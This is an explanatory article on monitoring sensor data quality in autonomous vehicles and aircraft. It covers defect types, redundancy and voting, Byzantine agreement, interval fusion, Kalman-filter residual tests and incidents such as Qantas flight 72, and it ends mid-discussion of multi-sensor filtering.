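# Monitoring data quality in autonomous systems and detecting false or corrupted input data

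## What bad data is and where it enters an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and does it with little or no human help. Examples include driverless cars, drones, crewless ships and aircraft flight computers. These machines depend on data for all their contact with the world, so bad data can cause dangerous behaviour even when every component that uses the data works correctly. A car may brake hard for an obstacle that does not exist, or a drone may hold its course precisely relative to a position that is a kilometre wrong. Monitoring data quality means checking whether the data are good enough to act on, finding the bad part when they are not, and getting the machine to a safe response in time. Control engineers, statisticians, security researchers and machine-learning researchers have worked on the problem, often separately,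 and they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

### Two routes from data to behaviour

Data affect what the machine does by two routes. The live route runs from sensors to movement many times a second. Perception software turns raw measurements into objects such as a pedestrian, a lane marking or a lorry ahead. Other software combines measurements into a state estimate, the system's best current values for quantities such as position and speed. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Zhou, Chen and Sha (2025), in *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving*, place a prediction step between perception and planning to work out where the detected objects will go next. They also mention end-to-end designs, which merge these stages. An error in an early stage can affect every stage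 after it. For example, a planner that receives the wrong position will produce a sensible path that starts from the wrong place.

Five kinds of sensor are common in autonomous systems. A camera is cheap and records detailed images, but it performs poorly in glare, darkness and bad weather. Lidar sends out laser light and times the reflections (some units measure a shift in frequency instead) to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves to measure the distance, direction and speed of objects, and it copes with darkness and most weather far better than a camera. An inertial sensor measures the machine's own acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, but small errors accumulate when software adds up the readings to estimate position. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates position and time from faint radio signals sent by satellites such as those of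 GPS.

Bad data can enter through training, before the machine operates. Developers collect examples, people or software label them, and a training procedure fits a model to the labelled examples. Perception software in a driverless car usually contains such models, so mistakes in the examples can later cause mistakes on the road. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) lists four sources of driving examples: recordings of real driving, simulation, generative AI and public datasets. The paper rates real recordings as the most accurate and most expensive source, and notes that they mostly repeat ordinary scenes and contain very few of the rare dangerous ones.

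A dataset can also cause a model to perform badly even if every record in it is correct. Reis and colleagues take three ways this happens from ISO 8800, a standard on AI in road vehicles. The dataset can become outdated, for example when electric scooters become common on streets that were recorded before they arrived. Developers can reuse it for a car whose sensors are positioned or calibrated differently. It can also be unbalanced, with too little variety and too many copies of the common case. Unlike a broken sensor, which affects one vehicle for as long as the defect lasts, a bad training set affects every vehicle that runs the model, and the live readings may all look normal.

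### Good enough for what?

ISO 5259, the international standard on data quality for machine learning, ties quality to an organisation's requirements in a specific context. Reis and colleagues, following earlier work, summarise this as "fitness of use". Four dimensions matter most for a machine that moves. Accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues call correctness, is how closely the data match the real world. Completeness is whether the data include everything the task requires. Consistency means that the data do not contradict one another, either across sensors or over time. Timeliness means that the data arrive, and the software finishes processing them, before a deadline.

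*A Governance Model for IoT Data in Global Manufacturing* (2026) turns these ideas into measurements for factory sensors. It measures completeness as the percentage of expected readings that arrived, and timeliness, which it calls freshness, as the age of a reading. Missing readings suggest a dead sensor or a lost network link, while stale ones suggest a slow network or a clock out of step. Accuracy is harder to measure. A machine can count its missing readings and check their timestamps, but to measure the error in a reading it would need the true value, which is what the sensor is there to provide. Much of the work on detecting bad data consists of ways to find errors without knowing the true value.

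The same data can be good for one task and bad for another. If a lidar scan arrives half a second late, a car travelling at 30 metres a second has already moved 15 metres. The scan is then close to useless for emergency braking, but an accident investigator could still use it. Zhou and colleagues similarly say that timeliness and correctness may matter most for obstacle detection, while completeness may matter more for analysis after an event. They add that data about buildings beside a motorway is surplus for a car driving past, but a car that is trying to park needs more of that detail.

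More data is not always better. When Zhou and colleagues removed overlapping camera views from an object detector's training images, the detector could perform as well as before or better, although they tested this on only ten scenes. A quality score for a driving dataset means little unless the data's intended use is stated, but *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most studies of driving data describe features such as geographic coverage and sensor types, and that few define quality in relation to a task.

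### What a defective reading looks like

*A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira, 2017) sorts sensor defects by the shape of the output, regardless of cause. It mainly covers sensors in rivers, lakes and seas, but the same categories apply equally well to a car's speed sensor. The top row of the table gives the true speed of a car that gains half a metre per second every second, and each row below adds one defect.

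| Defect | Readings, one per second (m/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0, 20.5, 21.0, 21.5, 22.0, 22.5 | The readings match the true speed |
| Noise | 20.2, 20.3, 21.1, 21.2, 22.3, 22.4 | Small random errors scatter the readings |
| Bias | 22.0, 22.5, 23.0, 23.5, 24.0, 24.5 | Every reading is 2.0 too high |
| Drift | 20.0, 20.8, 21.6, 22.4, 23.2, 24.0 | The error grows by 0.3 each second |
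| Stuck value | 20.0, 20.5, 21.0, 21.0, 21.0, 21.0 | The output freezes at the third reading |
| Spike | 20.0, 20.5, 21.0, 58.0, 22.0, 22.5 | One reading is wildly wrong |
| Dropout | 20.0, 20.5, 21.0, –, –, 22.5 | Two readings never arrive |
| Delay | 19.0, 19.5, 20.0, 20.5, 21.0, 21.5 | Each reading arrives two seconds late |

The spike and the dropout are easy to see. Several of the other rows are harder to detect because each could be a believable record of a different journey. The biased row could come from a faster car, the drifting row from one that accelerates harder, and the stuck row from one that has settled at a steady speed. The delayed row is exactly 1.0 too low throughout, so its values look the same as those of a biased sensor, but a reliable timestamp could reveal the delay. Jesus and colleagues add another defect, trimming, in which a sensor reads correctly within some range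 and distorts or clips anything beyond it.

These errors also need different remedies. Noise is random, so averaging many readings reduces it. Averaging does not remove a bias, so the mean of a thousand biased readings is precise but still wrong. Engineers usually correct bias and drift through calibration, exposing the sensor to known values and adjusting its output to match. Spikes can have a harmless physical cause. Jesus and colleagues give the example of a sensor that measures the light in a room just as a camera flash goes off.

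Data can also be corrupted on the link between the sensor and the computer. Communication protocols typically check each message for damage and discard the damaged ones, so a wrong value becomes a missing value. This is usually preferable, because a missing value is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong one.

### Corrupted, false, forged or merely strange

Corrupted data have been altered or damaged during sensing, processing, storage or transmission, while false data describe the world incorrectly. Data are often both, but they can be one without the other. A scratched lens corrupts every image, but a stop sign in the image may still be legible. If someone forges a satellite-navigation signal, which engineers call spoofing, a receiver can decode it correctly and output a false position even though nothing was damaged.

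Whether bad data comes from an accident or an attack matters a great deal when designing a check. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024) separate premeditated anomalies from non-premeditated ones in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*. An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can keep false readings just under it, whereas a failing wire produces errors without regard to the threshold. It is often impossible to tell an accident from an attack using the readings alone because, as Zhao and colleagues stress, one symptom can have several sources. Attackers can also plant bad examples in the training set, which researchers call poisoning.

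Accurate inputs can also cause errors. A camera may deliver a sharp, accurate picture of a lorry lying on its side, and the perception model may misread it because its training set held only upright lorries. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the data the model was trained on. A second camera would not help expose the problem, because both pictures would be accurate.

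### Fault, error, failure, and fog

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. A fault may produce an error, which is a difference between a measured or computed value and the correct one. The error may then lead to a failure, the end of an intended behaviour. For the stuck sensor in the table, the fault is a frozen chip, the error is a reading of 21.0 when the car is travelling at 22.5, and the failure is that the cruise control no longer holds its set speed.

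A fault can lie dormant for years without causing an error, and a system that catches an error early enough can avoid a failure, which is the reason for monitoring. The chain from fault to error to failure also repeats at each level of the machine. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated driving, notes that a subsystem in an error state can be a fault for the larger system. It also divides faults into permanent, intermittent and transient ones. An intermittent fault comes and goes, sometimes because a component is close to breaking down.

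Fog does not fit this scheme because it degrades lidar data without causing a fault under the strict definition. In thick fog, droplets scatter the lidar's light, so its range shrinks and distant objects vanish from the point cloud, but no part of the lidar is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers such cases as hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning a specification that leaves something out or a component that works as designed but does not perform well enough. BSI, the British standards body, describes the subject as hazardous behaviour in the absence of faults.

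Under ISO 21448, the fog is a triggering condition, which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains as a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. A sensor in fog can pass every electrical self-test and still detect almost nothing. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025, so its wording may change.

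### Five places where trouble starts

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, bring the concerns of both standards into one scheme. They sort the troubles of cameras, lidar and radar by root cause and arrive at five origins:

- Hardware. A lidar's laser diode ages and puts out less light, so the sensor's range shrinks.
- Environmental. Radio waves bounce off roadside structures, and the radar shows a ghost target where nothing stands.
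- Calibration. Vibration shifts a camera on its mount, and everything in its image lands slightly in the wrong place.
- Software. Firmware inside the sensor puts the wrong time on a frame. (Mistakes by the AI models further down the chain do not count here.)
- Synergistic. A small crack in a camera lens lets in moisture, and crack and condensation together distort the image in complicated, shifting ways.

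Possenti and colleagues use "fault" more loosely than ISO 26262 does, to include bad weather. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262, environmental ones under ISO 21448, and synergistic ones somewhere between the two. The boundaries between fault types are slightly blurred. For instance, heat can cause a hardware fault by bending a part, or a calibration fault by slowly shifting a sensor's settings.

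This sorting suggests where to look. Software faults often leave missing, stale or empty frames, so a check on timestamps and frame order has a good chance of finding them. A calibration fault can go unnoticed until the sensors are compared, because each one can look healthy by itself. For hardware and environmental problems, Possenti and colleagues suggest health indicators for each type of sensor and diagnosis that uses several sensors together.

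The scheme leaves out inertial and satellite-navigation sensors. It also omits attacks, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a separate source of bad data. The synergistic category is more conjectural than the others because Possenti and colleagues built its entries by combining single faults, rather than from records of sensors that had failed in that way. They have released a toolkit that injects faults from all five categories into recorded data, so other researchers can at least test how their systems handle simulated faults.

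### The vocabulary of detection

Detection means noticing that something is wrong. Isolation means finding out which sensor or record is bad, and it can be much harder than detection. For example, an alarm about the car's position does not by itself show whether the satellite receiver or the inertial sensor is at fault. Zhao and colleagues add identification, which means working out the type, severity or cause of the fault. Recovery means getting usable data again, for example by switching to a spare sensor, requesting a lost message again or estimating a missing value from earlier ones.

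A detector raises a false alarm when it flags good data and makes a missed detection when it fails to flag bad data. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, as the speed readings show. A rule that flags any change of more than 5 m/s between readings catches the spike immediately but misses the drift. With a limit of 0.6 m/s, the rule catches the drift at the second reading, but it also flags the noisy row, where the scatter may be normal for a healthy sensor. It would also flag real changes in speed whenever a driver accelerated a bit harder. Neither limit catches the biased row, because a constant error does not alter the change from one reading to the next.

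A detector can reduce the false alarms by waiting for three consecutive suspicious changes. The noisy row then no longer sets off the alarm, and the drifting row still does, but only at the fourth reading. The detection delay, the time from the first bad data to the alarm, is two seconds here, in which the car travels about 42 metres. How long a detector can wait depends partly on the fault, as Possenti and colleagues note, since a transient fault may end before the detector has enough readings to identify it.

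## Checking one data stream and comparing duplicate sensors

The simplest checks use only one stream of readings. A range check rejects values that the quantity cannot take, such as a road speed of 400 m/s. A rate check, like the limit described earlier on the change between speed readings, rejects jumps that the machine cannot physically make. A staleness check reads each message's timestamp, or a counter that the sensor increases by one with each message, and raises an alarm when the newest message is too old or the counter stops.

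A frozen sensor can pass all three checks, because it may keep sending the same believable value in fresh messages. Engineers therefore sometimes add a check for readings that never vary. Real sensors nearly always produce a little noise, so constant readings are suspicious, although a parked car's speed sensor should read zero for hours.

A checksum lets a receiver detect whether a message was damaged in transit. The sender calculates a short number from the message's contents and sends it along with the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. Suppose a message holds the speeds 20, 21 and 22, and the checksum is their sum, 63. If interference turns the 21 into a 29, the receiver gets a sum of 71 and discards the message. A plain sum misses errors that cancel out, so real protocols use stronger codes.

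A built-in self-test checks a sensor's hardware instead of its readings. The sensor's own electronics test its memory, power supply and response to a known input, usually at start-up and then at intervals.

All of these checks miss a wrong value that looks plausible. The biased speed sensor described earlier passes the range, rate and staleness checks. Its checksum also matches, because a checksum shows only that the value arrived as the sensor sent it. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on a Qantas airliner that twice pitched nose-down by itself, describes a worse failure in one of the aircraft's sensor units. The unit had built-in tests for almost every problem its makers had thought of, but its processor occasionally began to put the label of one quantity on the value of another. The unit sent the resulting airspeeds and wing angles to other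 systems as valid data, and none of its tests could detect that kind of mistake. A checksum calculated after the mix-up would still have matched.

### When a particle flips a bit

Data can also change while stored in a computer. A computer stores numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a single energetic particle can flip one of them. Engineers call this a single-event upset. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system produce most of these particles, and eruptions on the Sun sometimes produce them too. The particles are far more common at an aircraft's cruising altitude than on the ground.

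The harm depends on which bit flips. In eight bits, a speed of 21 is 00010101. If the second bit from the left flips, the number becomes 01010101, or 85, and a range check for a car would probably catch it. If the last bit flips, the number becomes 20, which no range check will catch.

Extra bits protect data against most bit flips. One added parity bit, chosen to make the total number of 1s even, reveals that a single bit has flipped but not which one. Error-correcting memory uses several parity checks over overlapping groups of bits, so that the pattern of failed checks shows which bit flipped. A small classic version has seven bits, in positions 1 to 7. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit in position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail, and adding their numbers gives the position, 6. The memory then flips that bit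 back. Codes in common use correct one wrong bit in a word of memory and detect two, but three or more can go undetected.

In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the safety engineer Daniels (2026) points out that error-correcting memory does not protect against upsets in the processor's cache and registers. Aircraft makers mainly rely on several computers doing the same calculation, with a voter that picks the majority answer.

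Software can also detect and repair corrupted values in memory. When Daniels worked on the Airbus A380's landing-gear system, the developers kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted. If one copy changed, the software restored it from the other two and added one to a running count of corruptions. Without the inverted copy, a fault that set a whole block of memory to zeros would go undetected because all three copies would still match.

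Daniels suspects that such upsets happen quite often at altitude but has no figures. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, cites an estimate of around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of the solar storm of November 2025. At that rate, one kilobyte of critical data would have an upset about once in 17,000 hours. A single aircraft might never have one, but a fleet with thousands of aircraft in the air would have one every few hours.

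### The JetBlue upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped and it lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These facts come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose text appears on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). According to preliminary data in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

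Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) explained that its analysis had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In an alert to airlines the same day, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus attributed the problem to a vulnerability in the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. The vulnerability existed only when one version of that computer ran the L104 software standard. Earlier standards did not have it.

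European and US regulators immediately required airlines to return both ELACs on each affected aircraft to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight. The work took about three hours per aircraft, and FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that some 550 US aircraft might need it. SIDC puts the worldwide figure at about 6,000. The fix was quick enough to order on suspicion alone, so the speed of the recall is little evidence of how certain the cause was.

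The US investigation has confirmed much less than Airbus's statement suggests. The NTSB records the upset, the injuries and the examination of the ELACs at their manufacturer, Thales. It attributes the concern about ELAC software to Airbus's preliminary assessment and calls it a possible contributing factor. Daniels wrote in May 2026 that the investigation was still open and that Airbus had released nothing further. In July 2026, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, updated its order to allow newer approved replacements for L104. The updated order, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), still called the malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

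Even if a particle was responsible, its origin is uncertain. SIDC notes that no solar proton event was in progress that day and considers a cosmic ray more plausible. It also reports that Airbus used a simulator connected to real aircraft parts to rule out other causes until only a radiation upset was left. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than finding the flipped bit, which may have left no trace.

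BEA's notice gives a different account of the pitch-down, describing it as likely to have occurred during an ELAC switchover, when one of the two computers takes over from the other. JetBlue's report to the regulator, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, identified ELAC 2 as the cause, and the airline replaced it. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, and their lawyers allege that the switchover is evidence against the radiation account, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The two accounts may be compatible, because corrupted data in one ELAC could have caused the switchover.

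To explain how a software update could matter in a hardware event, Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channel did not cross-check, and that the software did not keep enough spare copies of critical data.

### Two sensors, three sensors and the median

Comparing duplicate sensors can catch plausible but wrong values that single-stream checks miss. Noise makes even healthy sensors disagree slightly, so the comparison needs a tolerance. If two speed sensors read 21.4 and 23.5 m/s and the tolerance is 1.0 m/s, the 2.1 m/s difference indicates a problem but not which sensor to believe. Two sensors are enough if the machine can safely stop or do without the measurement whenever they disagree.

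With three sensors, the system can use a majority vote. If the first and third agree, it can exclude the second. Computers that run the same calculation on the same inputs should produce identical bits, so a voter, the component that compares their outputs, can require an exact match. For noisy readings, the voter usually takes the median, the middle value after sorting.

The median limits the harm that one bad reading can do. If two good sensors read 21.4 and 21.6 and a faulty one reads 58, the mean is 33.7, far from both good readings, but the median is 21.6. With three sensors, the median always stays within the range of the two good readings, however wrong the third is. It equals the higher good reading if the bad value is above that range and the lower one if it is below. A bad value between the good readings becomes the median, but it can do little harm there.

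By the same argument, a system needs 2f + 1 sensors in total to tolerate f bad ones, so three for one fault and five for two. The median of 2f + 1 readings has f readings on either side. If the median were higher than every good reading, it and the f readings above it would all be bad, which is one more bad reading than the assumption allows. For the same reason, the median can't be lower than every good reading, so it always lies within the range of the good readings.

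However, taking the median does not remove the bad sensor. If one of three sensors has been dead for weeks, only two still work, and the next fault can make the output wrong. Designers therefore usually also compare each sensor with the median and exclude any that stays too far from it for too long. Setting these limits involves the same trade-off between false alarms and detection delay.

### When the voters have to agree with one another

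The 2f + 1 rule assumes a trusted voter that collects the readings, calculates one answer and passes it on. Because a single voter can fail, designers may instead have several computers exchange readings and vote separately. A faulty participant can then send different values to different computers, even if nobody has tampered with it. For example, a worn transmitter may put out a voltage halfway between a 0 and a 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1.

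In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed the Byzantine generals problem, in which some of the generals surrounding a city are traitors who send conflicting orders. They proved that if messages are unsigned, reaching agreement despite f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 participants in total, so tolerating one traitor takes at least four.

Three computers cannot be sure of agreeing when one of them is faulty. Suppose computer A sends an order to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. C receives "descend" from A, but B reports that A ordered "climb". Either A sent conflicting orders or B is misreporting, and C cannot tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. C must follow A's order if B is faulty, so it has to descend in both cases. By the same reasoning, B has to climb whenever it receives "climb" from A and hears "descend" from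 C. When A is faulty, the two healthy computers can therefore do opposite things.

A fourth computer, D, breaks the tie. If a faulty A sends "climb" to B and D but "descend" to C, the three exchange the orders they received. Each then has two climbs and one descend, so all three climb. If A is healthy and B is faulty, C and D each have the true order from A and a true report from the other, which outvote whatever B sends.

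Digital signatures remove the need for the fourth computer. If nobody can forge A's signature, B can send C the signed order to climb, and C can detect that A signed two conflicting orders. Both then apply the same fallback, such as holding the present course. Three computers can therefore agree despite one fault, provided that messages arrive within a known time. Signatures don't make the readings more accurate. A faulty sensor can sign a wrong speed and send the same value to every computer, and outvoting it still takes a majority of good readings.

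### Fusing intervals

A median ignores how accurate each sensor is. Keith Marzullo's method, published in 1990, treats a reading as an interval instead of a single number. A sensor that reads 10.2 metres and is accurate to 0.3 metres gives the interval from 9.9 to 10.5 metres. The sensor counts as correct if the true value lies in its interval. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The method finds every point that lies in at least n − f intervals and outputs the shortest interval that contains all those points.

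In this example, five sensors measure the distance to a wall that is 10.0 metres away. Sensor E is faulty because its interval does not include 10.0 metres.

| Sensor | Reading and stated accuracy (m) | Interval (m) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 ± 0.3 | 9.7 to 10.3 |
| B | 10.2 ± 0.3 | 9.9 to 10.5 |
| C | 9.8 ± 0.4 | 9.4 to 10.2 |
| D | 10.1 ± 0.3 | 9.8 to 10.4 |
| E (faulty) | 11.5 ± 1.4 | 10.1 to 12.9 |

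With five sensors and at most one fault, the method finds the points that at least four intervals share. Four intervals (A, B, C and D) overlap from 9.9 to 10.1, all five overlap from 10.1 to 10.2, and four (A, B, D and E) overlap from 10.2 to 10.3. No more than three overlap anywhere else. Marzullo's result is therefore the interval from 9.9 to 10.3, which contains the true distance.

The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, which Richard Brooks and S. Sitharama Iyengar published in 1996, also gives a single best value. It takes the midpoint of each region that enough intervals share and weights it by the number of intervals there:

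(4 × 10.00 + 5 × 10.15 + 4 × 10.25) / 13 = 10.13

The ordinary mean of the five readings is 10.32, so the faulty sensor distorts the result less here. The median is 10.1, slightly better than either. The interval methods add a range that must contain the true distance, as long as no more than one sensor is wrong.

Brooks and Iyengar designed their algorithm for networks where every sensor node exchanges intervals with all the others and calculates its own answer. A faulty node can then send different intervals to different neighbours, as in the Byzantine problem. Suppose E sends 11.5 ± 1.4 to node A but 8.4 ± 1.4 to node B. Node A gets 10.13, as above. For node B, at least four intervals overlap only between 9.9 and 10.2, so it gets 10.05. The values E sent differ by 3.1 metres, but the two nodes' answers differ by less than 0.1 metres, compared with 0.62 metres if they had used ordinary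 means.

The algorithm tolerates faults in fewer than a third of the nodes. The nodes' values need only end up close together, not exactly equal, which is usually enough for a physical quantity such as distance.

Both methods depend on accurate error margins. If a manufacturer quotes ±0.3 metres for a sensor that is often 0.5 metres out in the rain, the sensor and its duplicates will often count as faulty when it rains. The designer also has to choose f, the number of faulty sensors to allow for, in advance. A larger f makes the result safer but less precise, because it has to include points that fewer intervals share.

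### Qantas flight 72

A system with three sensors can act on bad data from one of them even when the other two work correctly. This happened on 7 October 2008 on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The bad data concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and stops producing enough lift, so the flight control computers push the nose down when they receive a very high value.

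The A330 had three units that measured angle of attack along with other air and motion data. According to the ATSB, the computers compared the three angle-of-attack values and, when all three were consistent, used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If the value from sensor 1 or 2 differed significantly from the other two, the computers instead used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds, by which time a brief spike would normally be over.

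The weak point was the end of the hold. The table shows the sequence with invented angles, where the true value is 2 degrees throughout.

| Time | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Value in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, the average of sensors 1 and 2 |
| 0 s, first spike | 50 | 2 | 2 | 2, held from before |
| 0.5 s | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, still held |
| 1.2 s, second spike | 50 | 2 | 2 | 26, the average of sensors 1 and 2 |

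The first spike triggered the hold, as intended. The second arrived just as the hold ended and the computers went back to the live average, so it went straight into the value they used. The computers responded to a stall that was not happening. The median of the three sensors would still have been 2 at that moment.

Unit 1 had been producing spikes for two minutes before the first pitch-down. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

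ATSB found no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this flaw in the algorithm had changed an aircraft's path. Peer review, a safety assessment, testing and simulation had not revealed it, largely because the designers had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. Only three episodes of such spikes are known in over 128 million hours of operation. The trigger for the unit's fault remains unknown. SIDC states that investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely, but ATSB's own summary says that there was not enough evidence to decide.

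Airbus's redesign still used the average of sensors 1 and 2. As ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* explains, it removed the 1.2-second hold and added further checks on whether the three values agreed. It also monitored each sensor for oscillation. If a unit failed this check, the system stopped using it for the rest of the flight. The old logic had treated each spike separately, but now repeated spikes could disqualify the unit that produced them.

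### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one of them at a time. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. In October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it, until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading from a single sensor. The two accidents killed 346 people.

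On Qantas Flight 72, the computers received redundant data but combined them in a flawed way. The original MCAS on the 737 MAX did not compare the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at all. A comparison would have caught the 20-degree difference between them, which is far outside any reasonable tolerance.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The comparison does not show which sensor is right, but this is not necessary because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The revision also limits how often MCAS can activate and how far it can move the tail, so a false reading that passes the comparison can do less harm.

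### Do duplicate sensors really fail independently?

The case for voting depends on the assumption that one sensor's failure does not make another's more likely. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail is about 3 in 100 million. Now suppose that 1 in 100 failures is a common-cause failure, meaning that its cause affects all three sensors. The chance of a common-cause failure during the flight is then 1 in a million, about 33 times the chance of at least two independent failures. Adding a fourth and fifth sensor of the same kind would barely reduce this chance.

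Identical sensors regularly fail together because they sit in the same weather, come from the same factory and are maintained by the same people. In 2009, ice crystals blocked several airspeed probes at once on Air France flight 447. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles as it climbed out of Bilbao. The flight computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, because it disagreed with the other two. They then put the aircraft into a descent that the crew stopped only by switching off some of the air data units.

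Duplicate computers can also share a design flaw. On Qantas flight 72, the flight control computers all used the same flawed algorithm, so comparing their outputs would not have exposed the flaw. Both elevator aileron computers (ELACs) on each affected A320 ran the L104 software. A radiation particle would normally hit only one of them, but if Airbus's account is right, the other had the same weakness.

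Having separate teams write the software helps less than expected. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different people make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

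The usual way to guard against one cause affecting all duplicate sensors is to use sensors of different kinds. Ice that blocks an airspeed probe does not affect a satellite-navigation receiver, and fog that stops a lidar from working leaves radar mostly unaffected. A car can compare its wheel-speed sensors with radar and satellite navigation, because no single physical cause is likely to give all of them the same wrong speed.

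Sensors of different types are harder to compare because they don't measure quite the same thing. A wheel sensor counts rotations, and software multiplies them by the size of the tyre. If wear makes that size wrong by 2 per cent, the error at 30 m/s is 0.6 m/s. A satellite-navigation speed that arrives 0.2 seconds late is out by another 1.0 m/s when the car brakes at 5 m/s². The two sensors can therefore differ by 1.6 m/s when both are working properly, so the tolerance has to be at least that wide, and a real bias of 1.0 m/s can go undetected. On ice the wheels may spin or lock, and the difference can then be huge even if neither sensor is faulty. A tighter tolerance is possible only if the software can predict how much the sensors should differ at each moment, which requires a model of how the car moves.

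## Testing measurements against a model of the system

A model of how a machine moves can stand in for a duplicate sensor. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s and accelerating at 0.5 m/s², its speed one second later should be 20.5 m/s, and software can compare that prediction with the next reading. Engineers call this analytical redundancy, because the second value comes from a calculation instead of another sensor. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is called the residual.

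A residual needs a tolerance, just as the difference between two sensors does. The tolerance should be narrower when the prediction is better. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, calculates both the prediction and its uncertainty.

### Predict, compare, correct

The filter stores a state estimate and the estimate's variance, which is the square of its standard deviation and measures how uncertain it is. For each reading, it goes through three steps. Here they are for the car's speed, with one reading per second:

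1. Predict. The model moves the estimate from 20.0 to 20.5 m/s. The old estimate has a standard deviation of 0.24 m/s. The model adds 0.18 m/s, because the road may slope or the engine may respond a little differently. Variances of independent errors add up, so the prediction has a variance of 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.30 m/s.
2. Compare. The sensor reads 21.1 m/s, so the residual r is 0.6 m/s. The sensor's own noise has a standard deviation of 0.40 m/s. The expected variance of the residual, S, is therefore 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.50 m/s.
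3. Correct. The filter moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction to the reading. The fraction, called the gain, is the prediction's share of the total variance, 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. The new estimate is 20.5 + 0.36 × 0.6 = 20.7 m/s, and its variance is (1 − 0.36) × 0.09 = 0.0576. That is a standard deviation of 0.24 m/s again, so S and the gain stay the same at every later step.

The test comes between the second and third steps. It uses the statistic g = r²/S, the square of the residual measured in standard deviations. If the model is right and the errors are Gaussian (following the bell curve), g has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 6.63 only 1 per cent of the time. Here g is 0.36 / 0.25 = 1.44, which is below 6.63, so the reading passes.

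Suppose the sensor suddenly develops the bias of 2.0 m/s from the earlier table of defects and reads 22.5 m/s. The residual is 2.0 m/s and g is 16, far above the threshold of 6.63, so the test catches an error that the single-stream checks miss. However, if the bias had been there when the filter started, the filter would have begun from 22.0 m/s and predicted 22.5 m/s, leaving a residual of zero. A test that uses a model of speed alone can therefore detect a constant bias only if the bias begins while the filter is running.

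With several sensors, r becomes a list of residuals and S becomes a matrix. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) gives this matrix as S = CPCᵀ + R.

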